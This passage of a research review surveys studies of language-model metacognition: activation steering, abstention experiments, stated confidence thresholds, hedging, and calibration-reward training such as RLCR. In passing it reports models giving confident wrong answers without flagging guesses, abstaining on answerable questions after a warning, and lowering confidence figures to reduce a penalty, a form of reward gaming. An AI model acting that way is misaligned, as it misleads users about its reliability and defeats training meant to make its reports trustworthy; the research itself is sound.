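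In Gemma 3 27B, a false claim in the prompt reduced the true answer's dominance, and the reduction was larger when the source was more authoritative. The true answer's typical lead was 0.45 with no false claim, −0.22 when the claim came from an anonymous Reddit post and −0.40 when it came from the encyclopaedia. Strengthening one answer in the activations shifted the models' final choice towards it in 67% to 85% of cases, so dominance captures something that influences behaviour.

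After seeing 30 labelled examples, the models then had to predict whether each answer's dominance was low, medium or high. Gemma and Llama 3.3 70B were right 42% to 54% of the time. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues compare this with 33% for random guessing, but the three levels were not equally common. Their figures imply that always choosing the most common level would have been right about 56% of the time on the most uneven set, higher than any of the models' scores. The models did better than that strategy on a measure that gives each level equal weight.

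Singh and colleagues had shown that a classifier could make such predictions from the two competing words alone. A further experiment partly addresses that objection because it changed the activations but not the text, so a classifier that saw only the text would have made the same predictions before and after the change. When the researchers strengthened the false answer inside Gemma, it rated that answer's dominance as high in 47% of cases, up from 17%. Strengthening an unrelated concept made little difference.

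The model's reports therefore depend on its activations, but this doesn't require the model to monitor them. Adding "New York" to the activations may have much the same effect as mentioning New York more prominently in the prompt, and the model could be responding to that effect. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues accept that their results don't establish a separate mechanism for monitoring.

They also looked for signs that models detect a conflict between the two answers and act on it. When the prompt told Llama to trust the user in a conflict, it adopted the user's false claim in 39% of low-conflict cases and 53% of high-conflict ones. Part of this rise may occur because a claim that barely affects the activations creates little conflict and is also unlikely to become the final answer. When the prompt told Llama to trust its own knowledge, adoption fell as conflict grew, from 11% to 7%. The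 same explanation can't account for this fall, which would be expected if Llama were using the conflict to decide when the instruction applied.

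## Whether models act on their uncertainty, with and without being asked

A model can have an estimate of its own confidence, as Gemma seems to, without acting on it. The estimate helps a reader only if it changes what the model does, for example by making it decline to answer, ask for a missing detail or add a warning. The title of *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* states one view, and the strongest evidence against that view comes from an experiment in which models could choose not to answer.

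### Giving models the option to abstain

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) turned 1,000 short factual questions from SimpleQA into multiple choice. For example, one question was who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the options were Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno, Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate (the answer is Sugeno). At first, the models had to pick one of the four options, and GPT-4o got 63.7% right. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to each option it chose, then adjusted these probabilities with a single temperature, chosen on other questions, to match the model's accuracy. Since the models couldn't yet abstain, this measure of confidence can't be a by-product of a decision to abstain.

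Kumaran and colleagues then asked the same questions with a fifth option of not answering. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option and added, "It's better to be safe than sorry." Every question actually had one.

| Model | Right when it had to answer | Abstained when it could | Right, of those it then answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% |
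| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% |

The last column is calculated from each model's shares of right and wrong answers. The paper's figures for Gemma and Qwen (60.5% and 73.1%) are slightly higher and don't match those shares. A fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, abstained on only 4% of the questions despite the warning, so Kumaran and colleagues left it out of the analysis. Their conclusions therefore cover only models that respond to such a warning.

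To see what the abstentions depended on, they fitted a curve that relates abstention to the confidence they had recorded earlier:

$$P(\text{abstain}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b \times \text{confidence})}}$$

Here $a$ is the model's general readiness to abstain, and $b$ is how steeply abstention falls as confidence rises. The model is equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence equals $a/b$, so this ratio is its implied threshold. Kumaran and colleagues put the threshold at about 77% for GPT-4o, after adjusting for question difficulty. But their values for confidence alone, $a$ = 2.746 and $b$ = 4.871, give 56%. Adding difficulty barely improved the fit, so it shouldn't move the threshold that far, and the true figure is uncertain. The other models' thresholds ranged from 38% for Gemma to 74% for DeepSeek.

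Confidence predicted GPT-4o's abstentions much better than the question's difficulty, its topic, or how easily a Wikipedia search found relevant text, with an effect about ten times as large as any of theirs. This is good evidence that GPT-4o was not reacting only to surface features of the question. Still, confidence left most of the abstentions unexplained. On a scale where 0 means no better than guessing from the overall abstention rate and 1 means perfect prediction, confidence alone scored 0.11 and all the predictors together scored 0.14.

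### Why accuracy rose so little

When given the option to abstain, GPT-4o declined to answer more than half of 1,000 questions, but its accuracy on those it did answer was only 5.4 percentage points higher than its original accuracy on the full set. It had first answered 637 correctly and 363 wrongly. With the option to abstain, it gave 300 right answers and 134 wrong ones. If its answers would otherwise have stayed the same, it withheld 53% of its right answers (337) and 63% of its wrong ones (229). This is a rough estimate, because GPT-4o's preferred option changed on about 18% of the questions. The 10-point difference is much smaller than the 39.4 points that Cacioli measured for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on other tasks.

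Poor confidence scores are only part of the reason. Kumaran and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.90 for GPT-4o's confidence, but they measured it on the questions they used to choose the temperature. On the questions in the experiment itself, the AUROC was 0.746. Even with that AUROC, GPT-4o would have got about 82% right if it had answered only the 434 questions on which its confidence was highest, assuming that the confidence scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. It actually got 69.1% right, so it used only some of the information in its token probabilities.

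One reason is that the models also relied on a less accurate signal. In a separate prompt, Kumaran and colleagues showed each model its earlier answer and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-step scale, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for the token probabilities. Yet in all four models, the ratings helped predict abstention even after the researchers controlled for the token probabilities.

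In the round without an abstain option, Gemma's activations just before its answer already predicted whether it would later abstain, well beyond what both measures of confidence could explain (an AUROC of 0.77). Kumaran and colleagues don't know what this extra information is. It seems to have little to do with whether the answer was right, since a probe for correctness added nothing to the prediction of abstention once they had accounted for confidence.

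### What steering changed

Kumaran and colleagues also steered Gemma to test whether confidence causes abstention, which correlations like these can't establish. They chose 25 questions with a large margin between Gemma's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining, and 25 with a small margin, all of which Gemma had answered correctly. They used the difference between the two groups' average activations as a direction for high confidence. On 500 other questions, Gemma abstained 28.2% of the time without steering, 66.5% when steered strongly towards low confidence, and 7.0% when steered strongly towards high confidence.

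The questions and the prompt stayed the same, so Gemma's abstentions must depend on its activations. It is less clear that the direction represents confidence, because the margin includes how much Gemma favoured the abstain option. Gemma gave that option an average of 12% in one group and 27% in the other, so the direction may instead represent willingness to abstain, which would produce the same swing. Lavi and colleagues' direction for unanswerable questions has a similar problem.

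Kumaran and colleagues try to separate the possible causes with *mediation analysis*, a statistical method that estimates how much of an effect occurs through each intermediate factor. They attribute 67.1% of the effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to the real answers, and 26.2% to a change in how Gemma turned confidence into a decision. But their measure of the shift includes the probability of the abstain option, and Gemma abstained whenever that option was the most probable. The measure is therefore almost the same as the outcome it is meant to explain, so it can't distinguish confidence from willingness to answer.

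Accuracy doesn't settle the matter either. Gemma got 59.2% of its answers right when steering made it answer a third of the questions, and 53.7% when steering made it answer 93%. These figures imply that it would have got about half of the extra questions right, so it was poor at choosing which questions to skip. A general reluctance to answer would have this effect, but so would acting on confidence that is a poor predictor of whether it is right, and Gemma's confidence had an AUROC of only 0.63. A better test would build the steering direction from the round without an abstain option and check whether it changed Gemma's stated confidence when abstaining hadn't been mentioned. Kumaran and colleagues used the later round because, they argued, a direction should come from the setting where it is applied.

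### Following a stated threshold

In the last part of the experiment, the prompt set a confidence threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The model had to estimate its chance of being right without writing it down, answer if the estimate was above the threshold, and otherwise choose a fifth option to consult an all-knowing model. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose and less when its earlier confidence was high, and the two effects were about equally strong. Its decisions therefore depended on both the instruction and something about its own state.

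GPT-4o didn't combine its confidence with the threshold as instructed, though. When its confidence was 80% and the threshold was 46%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer, even though it should have answered. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that it abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%. Picking one of the four options at random would be right 25% of the time, so it had no reason to abstain at that threshold.

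Given the same prompt, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues then had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt, and used the one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. With this wording, Gemma abstained more often when the threshold was higher and less often when its confidence was higher. Most of the paraphrases worked reasonably well. Since they all meant the same as the original, whether Gemma acted on its confidence depended partly on the wording of the prompt.

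Moon tested the effect of wording more directly, using the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed. In Moon's version, a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0 and abstaining scores the threshold $t$. As with penalties for wrong answers, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds $t$. Moon gave 500 short factual questions to 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and to some larger models. Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." to half the prompts.

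| Model | Abstained, rule only: threshold 0.5, then 0.9 | Abstained, rule and extra line: threshold 0.5, then 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 small versions | 24%, 19% | 93%, 92% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53%, 59% | 88%, 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19%, 19% | 63%, 66% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17%, 14% | 38%, 41% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 40%, 37% | 97%, 98% |

The extra line affected abstention far more than the threshold did. At a threshold of 0.75, the line raised the small models' average abstention from 20% to 91%. Even with no scoring rule in the prompt, it raised abstention from 4% to 54%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 without it, although a model that followed the rule would never abstain less at a higher threshold.

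Individual decisions were inconsistent too. A model with fixed confidence in an answer can't withhold it at one threshold and then give it at a stricter one. Without the extra line, Moon found such reversals on 13.5% of questions on average, and on 40.1% for one version. Moon concedes that the stated threshold might have changed the models' confidence.

With the extra line, the small models already abstained on 93% of questions at the lowest threshold, so they had little room to abstain more. They might also have estimated that almost every answer was more likely wrong than right. But four other models abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions, and their abstention rates barely changed with the threshold either.

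Moon also told the models how likely they were to be right, so that they did not have to judge this themselves. Moon showed each model its own earlier answer, gave it the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give the answer. If that probability was 70%, for example, the model should give the answer at a threshold of 0.5 and withhold it at 0.9. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 small versions averaged 0.037. They averaged 0.182 when the prompt contained only the numbers and no question. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 with a question, so it could partly apply a threshold to a probability it was given. On ordinary questions, where it had to supply the probability itself, its abstention rose by only about three points.

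Small models may be worse at this, since GPT-4o and the leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose. But even those models didn't fully comply with the threshold.

The small models had information they could have used to decide when to answer. Moon converted each model's P(True) into a calibrated probability using marked answers. A simple rule outside the model then gave the answer only if that probability exceeded the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the rule answered 46% of the questions, and 71% of those answers were right. At 0.75 it answered 17%, with 82% right, and at 0.9 it answered 4%, with 89% right. The conversion didn't transfer reliably to other questions. When Moon calibrated it on TriviaQA and applied it to the more obscure questions in PopQA, the rule answered too often at a threshold of 0.75 and did worse than never answering.

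### Paying a model to say "I don't know"

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tried to improve models' decisions about whether to answer, using a prompt with three parts: a request for the model's confidence in its answer; a stated payoff of 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know"; and five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. When a model abstained, the researchers asked for its best guess to see whether it had been right to abstain.

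The table shows results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA. The last column is the percentage of wrong answers it withheld minus the percentage of right answers it withheld, so withholding both at the same rate scores 0.

| Prompt or method | Questions answered | Wrong, of those answered | Wrong withheld minus right withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 97% | 53% | 4 points |
| Told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29% | 22% | 35 points |
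| All three parts | 56% | 36% | 44 points |
| Without the payoffs | 76% | 43% | 33 points |
| Without stated confidence | 25% | 26% | 30 points |
| Without the principles | 68% | 42% | 38 points |
| Outside cut-off on stated confidence | 56% | 32% | 48 points |

Given only the question, GPT-5 mini answered almost everything and got more than half of it wrong. With the full prompt, it withheld 64% of its wrong answers and 19% of its right ones. The prompt adds no information about any particular question, so the model must already have had some basis for choosing which answers to withhold. Without the prompt's request for a confidence figure, the model abstained on three quarters of the questions and was worse at choosing which ones. Rating an answer may lead the model to use information that it otherwise wouldn't when deciding whether to answer.

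A plain instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain had very different effects on different models. GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70%, and Llama 3 8B answered 0.2%. Differences in what the models knew can't account for this range. Given the full prompt instead, Llama answered 45% of the questions and withheld wrong answers much more often than right ones.

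Under these payoffs, answering beats abstaining only when the chance $p$ of being right is above 0.7, because answering scores $p - (1-p)$ on average and abstaining scores 0.4. GPT-5 mini was right on about 64.5% of the questions it answered, so it averaged 0.645 − 0.355 = 0.29 points per answer. It would have scored higher by saying "I don't know" every time. The prompt improved its choice of which questions to answer but did not make it follow the stated payoffs.

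Zong and colleagues also tried extreme payoffs, such as −100 for a wrong answer. The reward for abstaining affected the model's decisions far more than the penalty for wrong answers or the reward for right ones. Moon found that raising the reward for abstaining did almost nothing, but the two results may be compatible. Moon suggests that whether a prompt rewards abstaining at all matters much more than the size of the reward. If so, models treat the reward as a sign that abstaining is acceptable, and don't weigh it against their chance of being right.

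Zong and colleagues ranked GPT-5 mini's answers by stated confidence and kept the most confident ones, as many as the model had chosen to give under the full prompt. This simple cut-off did slightly better than the model's own decisions (last row of the table), which calls for the same caution as Moon's outside rule. For Gemini and Llama, however, the full prompt did better than the cut-off. The researchers report an average improvement of 28.7% over the best comparable method, but most of that comes from Llama.

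### When the information isn't there

*When Confidence Fails* (2026) tests models on medical questions from which the researchers had removed the correct option. Most models still picked one of the remaining options, even when they could choose "insufficient information". But when a prompt warned them about questions with no correct option, Gemma and GPT-4o often declined to answer questions that did have one. Models can evidently abstain too little or too much, depending on the prompt, and the warning may affect them more than whether the correct answer is missing.

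Giving models an explicit option to express uncertainty is sometimes enough to make them do so. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on questions about preferences that the given facts don't settle. For example, if we know only that someone prefers tea to both coffee and juice, we can't say how they would rank coffee and juice. Models filled such gaps with predictable assumptions, such as putting the remaining items in alphabetical order, instead of pointing them out. Offering an "uncertain" option eliminated this behaviour in some settings but not in others. Where it worked, the models could probably already recognise the gap and needed only a way to report it, but they may not have noticed it in the other settings.

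A model that lacks information can often get more. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, 2026) gives the example of a patient who has been tired for two months. Iron deficiency is a plausible diagnosis, but further blood tests might reveal coeliac disease as the cause. To test whether models can tell when they need such tests, the researchers made several versions of each medical case. One version might contain only the patient's history, while another might add a physical examination or a scan. They did the same with general questions that require several facts.

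For each version, they sampled repeated answers to find how often the model was right. This is a better test of whether the model has enough information than checking that all the evidence is present, because a model may know enough to answer correctly without some of it. Before the model answered, they also asked it whether to answer now or seek more information, and recorded the probability it gave to answering now.

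Before any special training, the probability that Kimi K2.6 and two Qwen models gave to answering now predicted success with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.79, but it was often badly calibrated. On one set of hospital cases, rescaling Kimi's probabilities to fit its past results cut the Brier score from 0.219 to 0.124 without changing their order. The probabilities therefore ranked cases fairly well by the models' chance of getting them right, but did not show how much evidence was enough. Li and colleagues note that models tend to answer even when they have too little evidence. In this test, the models were asked directly whether the information was sufficient, a question users rarely ask.

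### Asking and hedging in ordinary use

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, tested what models do when the prompt doesn't mention confidence or offer the option of not answering. They wrote a second version of 142 factual questions, leaving out the person or thing each was about. "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five open models from Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and Nvidia answered both versions, giving 710 replies to each. Because each question was compared with its own altered version, differences in difficulty between questions couldn't explain the results.

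| Outcome | Full question | Missing referent |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for clarification or declined | 1.7% | 33.7% |
| Answered correctly | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Answered wrongly | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Hedged, of correct answers | 8.2% | 16.4% |
| Hedged, of wrong answers | 22.3% | 27.3% |

Without being told to, the five models asked what the user meant, or declined to answer, in about a third of the cases where they should have (31.7% to 35.9%, depending on the model). They almost never did so when the question was complete, and most of the 12 exceptions were multiple-choice questions whose options the researchers had left out.

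This is the kind of default behaviour that a stable mode would need, though it requires little self-knowledge, because anyone who reads "this chief" can see that the question doesn't identify a chief. The models still answered two thirds of such questions, and 52.0% of those answers were wrong, compared with 39.1% of their answers to the full versions. They sometimes guessed correctly because some of the shortened questions still contained clues.

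Guessing would do less harm if readers were told about it, but only 27 of the models' 471 answers to incomplete questions (5.7%) mentioned that something was missing or stated who or what the model had assumed the question was about. A reader who asked about "this chief" and got the name of a tribe would usually have no sign that the model had guessed which chief was meant.

Hedging was also a poor guide to whether an answer was wrong. Across both versions, the models hedged only 24.7% of their wrong answers, compared with 11.1% of their right ones, and hedging separated the two with an AUROC of only 0.56. Sadi and colleagues found no clear difference in how often the models hedged wrong answers to complete and incomplete questions. They counted phrases such as "I think" and "might" as hedges but not weaker ones such as "likely" and "generally", so some of the answers they counted as unhedged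 did contain a mild qualification.

The system prompt's instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" probably made the models less likely to ask a question or add a caveat, since it favours short, direct answers. In Moon's experiment, an instruction to reply briefly lowered abstention from 20% to 9% at a threshold of 0.75. Many real applications also call for short answers, so the results may still reflect how models behave in them.

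This behaviour is easy to score wrongly. Two members of the team marked the replies, and they agreed about correctness on 92.5% of those they both marked. But both had counted requests for clarification as wrong answers. The researchers noticed this afterwards and changed 247 marks, nearly all on incomplete questions. A benchmark that made the same mistake would penalise a model for asking for information it needed.

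Sadi and colleagues turned reasoning off in two of the models and set it to the lowest available level in the other three. More reasoning might help a model notice that it doesn't know which chief the user means. However, according to *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, AbstentionBench found that training a model to reason can make it worse at abstaining. The reasoning models in that benchmark date from early 2025 or before, so the result may not hold for current ones. Still, it is a reason to doubt that a model that has learned to check its calculations will also check whether it should answer at all.

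## Whether training produces a general habit or a local one

Training a model to reason can make it worse at abstaining. Training it to judge its own answers might help, and most attempts do succeed on questions like those in the training set. The model could have learned to use some internal signal, which should also help on new subjects, or it could have learned only which familiar questions it tends to get wrong.

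Developers can train several kinds of behaviour:

| What they train | What they compare it with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A confidence figure | Whether the answer was right | "60%" after an answer |
| The wording | How far repeated answers agree | "I think it was 1957" |
| The decision to abstain | Whether the model would have been right, or whether the question has an answer | "I don't know" |
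| A separate report after the answer | What the model actually did | Admitting that it ignored an instruction |

Training a model to handle uncertainty or error in one way doesn't guarantee that it will learn the others. A model can report 40% confidence in an answer and still give it, or abstain sensibly but give useless confidence figures. Some trained habits do carry over. In Tsui's work, a habit of correction learned from examples in other subjects spread to mathematics.

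### Rewarding an honest figure

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually gives a model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a careful solution. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty for misplaced confidence. Their model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of how uncertain it is, and a confidence figure $q$ between 0 and 1. The reward is

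$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The part after the minus sign is the Brier score for a single answer. Damani and colleagues call the method RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards.

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
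| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |

The honest figure does best, and this holds for any chance $p$ of being right, because the average reward works out as

$$p^2 - (q - p)^2$$

The second term is zero only when $q$ equals $p$. The reward is then $p^2$, which is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so the model also has an incentive to choose the best answer available.

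The reward must include a point for a right answer, because with the penalty alone a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0%, while an honest 60% would lose 0.24 on average. Damani and colleagues also use a penalty with an upper limit, which avoids a problem with a common alternative, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. Under that penalty, an honest 60% would lose 0.67 on average, more than the 0.6 points the answer gains, so the deliberately wrong answer would again score higher.

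The reward also favours distinguishing questions the model is likely to get right from those it is likely to get wrong. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half its questions and a 30% chance on the rest. If it always states 60% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated and earns an average reward of 0.36. If it states 90% on the first half and 30% on the second, it earns 0.45. But the reward gives the model no incentive to withhold an answer, because the average reward for answering with honestly stated confidence is never below zero.

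In small models, the choice of reward affects calibration as expected. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compares several rewards on a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. The version rewarded only for right answers was the most overconfident, while the version trained with a Brier penalty was well calibrated.

### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

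Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the facts it needed to answer. They then tested it on six other datasets, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Model | HotpotQA: accuracy, AUROC, ECE | Other six: accuracy, AUROC, ECE |
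|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7%, 0.54, 0.53 | 53.3%, 0.54, 0.40 |
| Rewarded for right answers only | 63.0%, 0.50, 0.37 | 53.9%, 0.50, 0.46 |
| The same, judged by a separate trained classifier | 63.0%, 0.66, 0.07 | 53.9%, 0.58, 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1%, 0.69, 0.03 | 56.2%, 0.68, 0.21 |

On unfamiliar questions, rewarding only right answers made calibration worse, while RLCR roughly halved the original model's calibration error. RLCR's AUROC barely changed between familiar and unfamiliar questions, but its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.21. The model could therefore rank its answers by likely correctness about as well on unfamiliar questions, but its stated confidence no longer matched how often it was right. A developer with some answers from the new subject already marked right or wrong could correct the confidence figures without retraining the model.

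Training on mathematics generalised less well. The AUROC was 0.67 on mathematics but 0.60 on five other datasets, and the calibration error rose from 0.10 to 0.25. In another version, the model first learned from 500 examples of uncertainty analysis written by DeepSeek-R1. This raised the AUROC on the other datasets to 0.66 and cut the calibration error to 0.18, but accuracy on them fell to 43.8%, below the model's 47.8% before any training.

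The model also contradicted itself more on unfamiliar questions. If it gives several different answers to a question with only one correct answer, its confidence levels should add up to no more than 100%. The totals were close to that limit on HotpotQA but exceeded it on unfamiliar datasets, though they were still closer to 100% than those of the model rewarded only for right answers.

Writing out an analysis of its uncertainty improved the model's calibration, but the reward mattered more. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's calibration error on unfamiliar questions rose from 0.21 to 0.26. The model rewarded only for right answers still had an error of 0.39 when asked to write the same analysis, down from 0.46 without it.

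*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that RLCR and two similar methods improved the Brier score and calibration error as training went on, but made AUROC worse. The models tried only a few different confidence figures for each question, so the reward could reinforce only those few. A model can also reduce its penalty by lowering all its figures, without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An extra round of fine-tuning beforehand doubled the number of figures the models tried and improved all three measures.

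### Training faithful wording

People seldom use percentages in ordinary replies, so training a model to give a confidence score helps most readers only if the score is put into words. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) do this in two stages in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*. They aim for faithfulness as Yona and colleagues define it, which means that the model's hedges should match how much its repeated answers agree, whether or not those answers are true.

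In the first stage, the model writes a confidence score after each sentence. The researchers compare each score with the agreement between repeated replies and count it as faithful if the two are close. They also ask the model to estimate what share of its scores are faithful, and grade this estimate:

$$Z = 1 - (\text{estimated share} - \text{actual share})^2$$

If three of four scores are faithful, the actual share is 0.75. A model that estimates 0.75 gets a $Z$ of 1, and one that estimates 0.25 gets a $Z$ of 0.75.

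Reinforcement learning makes replies more likely when they score better than other replies to the same prompt. When a reply is more faithful than average, Liu and colleagues multiply its advantage in faithfulness by $1 + Z$, which is 2 for the accurate estimate and 1.75 for the poor one. Replies with below-average faithfulness get no bonus, so a model can't make up for unfaithful scores by judging them accurately.

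The second stage involves no training. Another language model receives the reply, a list of hedges suited to each score, and details such as the intended audience, then rewrites the reply. Developers can therefore change the tone without repeating the expensive training. But the hedges come from this built-in step, and the trained model hasn't itself acquired a habit of hedging.

Liu and colleagues trained on a single dataset and report better faithfulness across ten tasks, which is wide transfer, though faithfulness is easier to achieve than truth. The metacognitive feedback improved results by up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning. Human judges preferred the rewritten hedges to those of the strongest rival method in 96% of comparisons on average.

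### What ten models learned about their own accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, tested directly whether training teaches models to predict when they are right or only when their answers agree. They used ten open models, mostly with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. Like Kadavath and colleagues with P(IK), they trained the models to predict their accuracy before answering. They kept whole topics out of training, so a model might train on surgery and psychiatry and then be tested on ophthalmology.

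For each question, accuracy is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. Output consistency measures how concentrated its probabilities are, whichever option they favour:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln M}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the probabilities and $M$ is the number of options. Consistency is 0 when the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 when it puts everything on one option. Three cases with four options show how the two measures differ:

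| The model's probabilities | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 97% on the right option, 1% on each of the others | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 25% on each option | 0.25 | 0 |
| 97% on one wrong option, 1% on each of the others | 0.01 | 0.88 |

In the last case, the model picks the same wrong option almost every time. A prediction based on accuracy would be close to zero, but one based on consistency would be as high as it is for the right answer in the first case.

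Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics the models had not practised. On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated more strongly with the consistency of its answers (0.94) than with their accuracy (0.81), and it was far too high on many questions where the model consistently chose a wrong option. On arithmetic, its confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

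Yax and colleagues attribute the contrast to how far the test questions were from the training questions. The models trained on arithmetic had been given easy addition and harder multiplication, and their arithmetic test used easy multiplication. When these models judged science or medical questions instead, their confidence followed consistency more closely than accuracy. For models trained on science or medicine, confidence followed consistency in every subject. Across 38,581 test questions, confidence matched consistency more closely the further a question was from those in training (a correlation of 0.49).

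Models learned to track consistency early in training, and this ability carried over to new topics. On science and medicine, they later learned to predict their accuracy on the training questions almost perfectly, but this skill did not carry over to the held-out topics. Yax and colleagues compare predicting accuracy in this way to being an outside observer who learns from someone's record where that person tends to fail. Tracking consistency is closer to self-knowledge, because the model uses a property of its own state.

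There is a simple reason why training would favour consistency on new questions. Suppose a model's probabilities are well calibrated, so that an option with 97% is correct 97% of the time. The best forecast of the model's accuracy is then the sum of the squared probabilities:

$$0.97^2 + 3 \times 0.01^2 \approx 0.94$$

This forecast depends only on how concentrated the probabilities are. With four options, it can't fall below 25%, its value when all four are equally likely. Qwen's predictions on medical questions never fell below 25% either, although its accuracy on many of them did. We would expect this from a model that could use its own answer probabilities but had no other evidence about which option was correct.

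Yax and colleagues repeated the experiment with a probe halfway through the network, to test whether consistency had been easy to read only because the last layer leads straight to the answer. The correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55 and the special ability on arithmetic nearly disappeared, but confidence still followed consistency on science and medicine. Information about consistency must therefore be present well before the final layer.

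The improvement from 0.04 to 0.73 overstates what training alone achieved, because the method of measuring confidence also changed. Before training, Yax and colleagues asked the models to state their confidence as a percentage, and gave chat models plain text without their usual chat format. After training, they read the number from a probe. They also added *adapters*, small sets of trainable weights, which changed the activations that the probe read. A probe trained on the unchanged models would have been a fairer starting point.

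The trained models could also no longer answer the questions, because the adapters only predicted accuracy. A developer would have to run the original model for the answer and the adapted one for the confidence estimate. RLCR is closer to a usable assistant in this respect, because it trains one model to do both.

Tracking consistency is still useful. In a competent model, consistent answers are usually right, which is why confidence that mainly followed consistency correlated at 0.81 with accuracy on medical questions. But like semantic entropy, tracking consistency fails on mistakes that a model makes every time. The arithmetic results suggest that models can learn to predict some of these mistakes, but only on questions similar to those they trained on. A developer with a narrow product, such as a tool for one medical specialty, could train on that specialty's questions, but a general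 assistant receives too many kinds of question for this to work.

### From a decision to a stated figure

A trained habit can also spread from one way of expressing uncertainty to another. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models*, a study from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, tests this in Llama 3.1 8B with two tasks. In one, the model states its confidence as a figure. In the other, called the Delegate Game, it either answers a question or hands it over. Training the model only on the Delegate Game also improved the confidence figures it gave in the first task.

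The study's explanation is that the model already had a weak internal estimate of its uncertainty, and training connected this estimate to its reports and decisions. The base model's stated confidence already reflected its uncertainty better than chance. After training, a probe could read that uncertainty more easily from the activations behind the stated confidence. Changing the activations along the relevant directions altered the stated confidence but left answer accuracy mostly unchanged.

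*Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the reasoning behind tests of this kind. If a model uses the same internal estimate to state its confidence as a number and to choose which of two questions it is more likely to get right, training on one task should improve the other. Training shouldn't carry over if the model uses a separate shortcut for each task.

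Decisions may be a good place to start training. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) used an earlier delegation game designed to discourage models from relying on how hard a question looks. After accounting for such surface cues, the researchers found that a model's decisions to delegate usually followed its uncertainty over the options more closely than its stated confidence did.

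The ICML study and Yax and colleagues measured different things, which may explain why their findings seem to disagree. The ICML study compared the model's stated confidence with how uncertain it was between the options, not with whether its answer was right. That uncertainty is close to the opposite of output consistency, the signal that Yax and colleagues found to transfer. The improvement could therefore be real and general, but the model might still state high confidence in a wrong answer that it gives every time.

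In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, the source of the coal question, researchers first taught a model facts about fictional things, then trained it to assess its own knowledge of ordinary trivia. The model became better at judging what it knew of the fictional facts, although it had never been trained to assess them. A memorised list of subjects it was good at couldn't explain this. The improvement also carried over to other datasets and to languages other than English.

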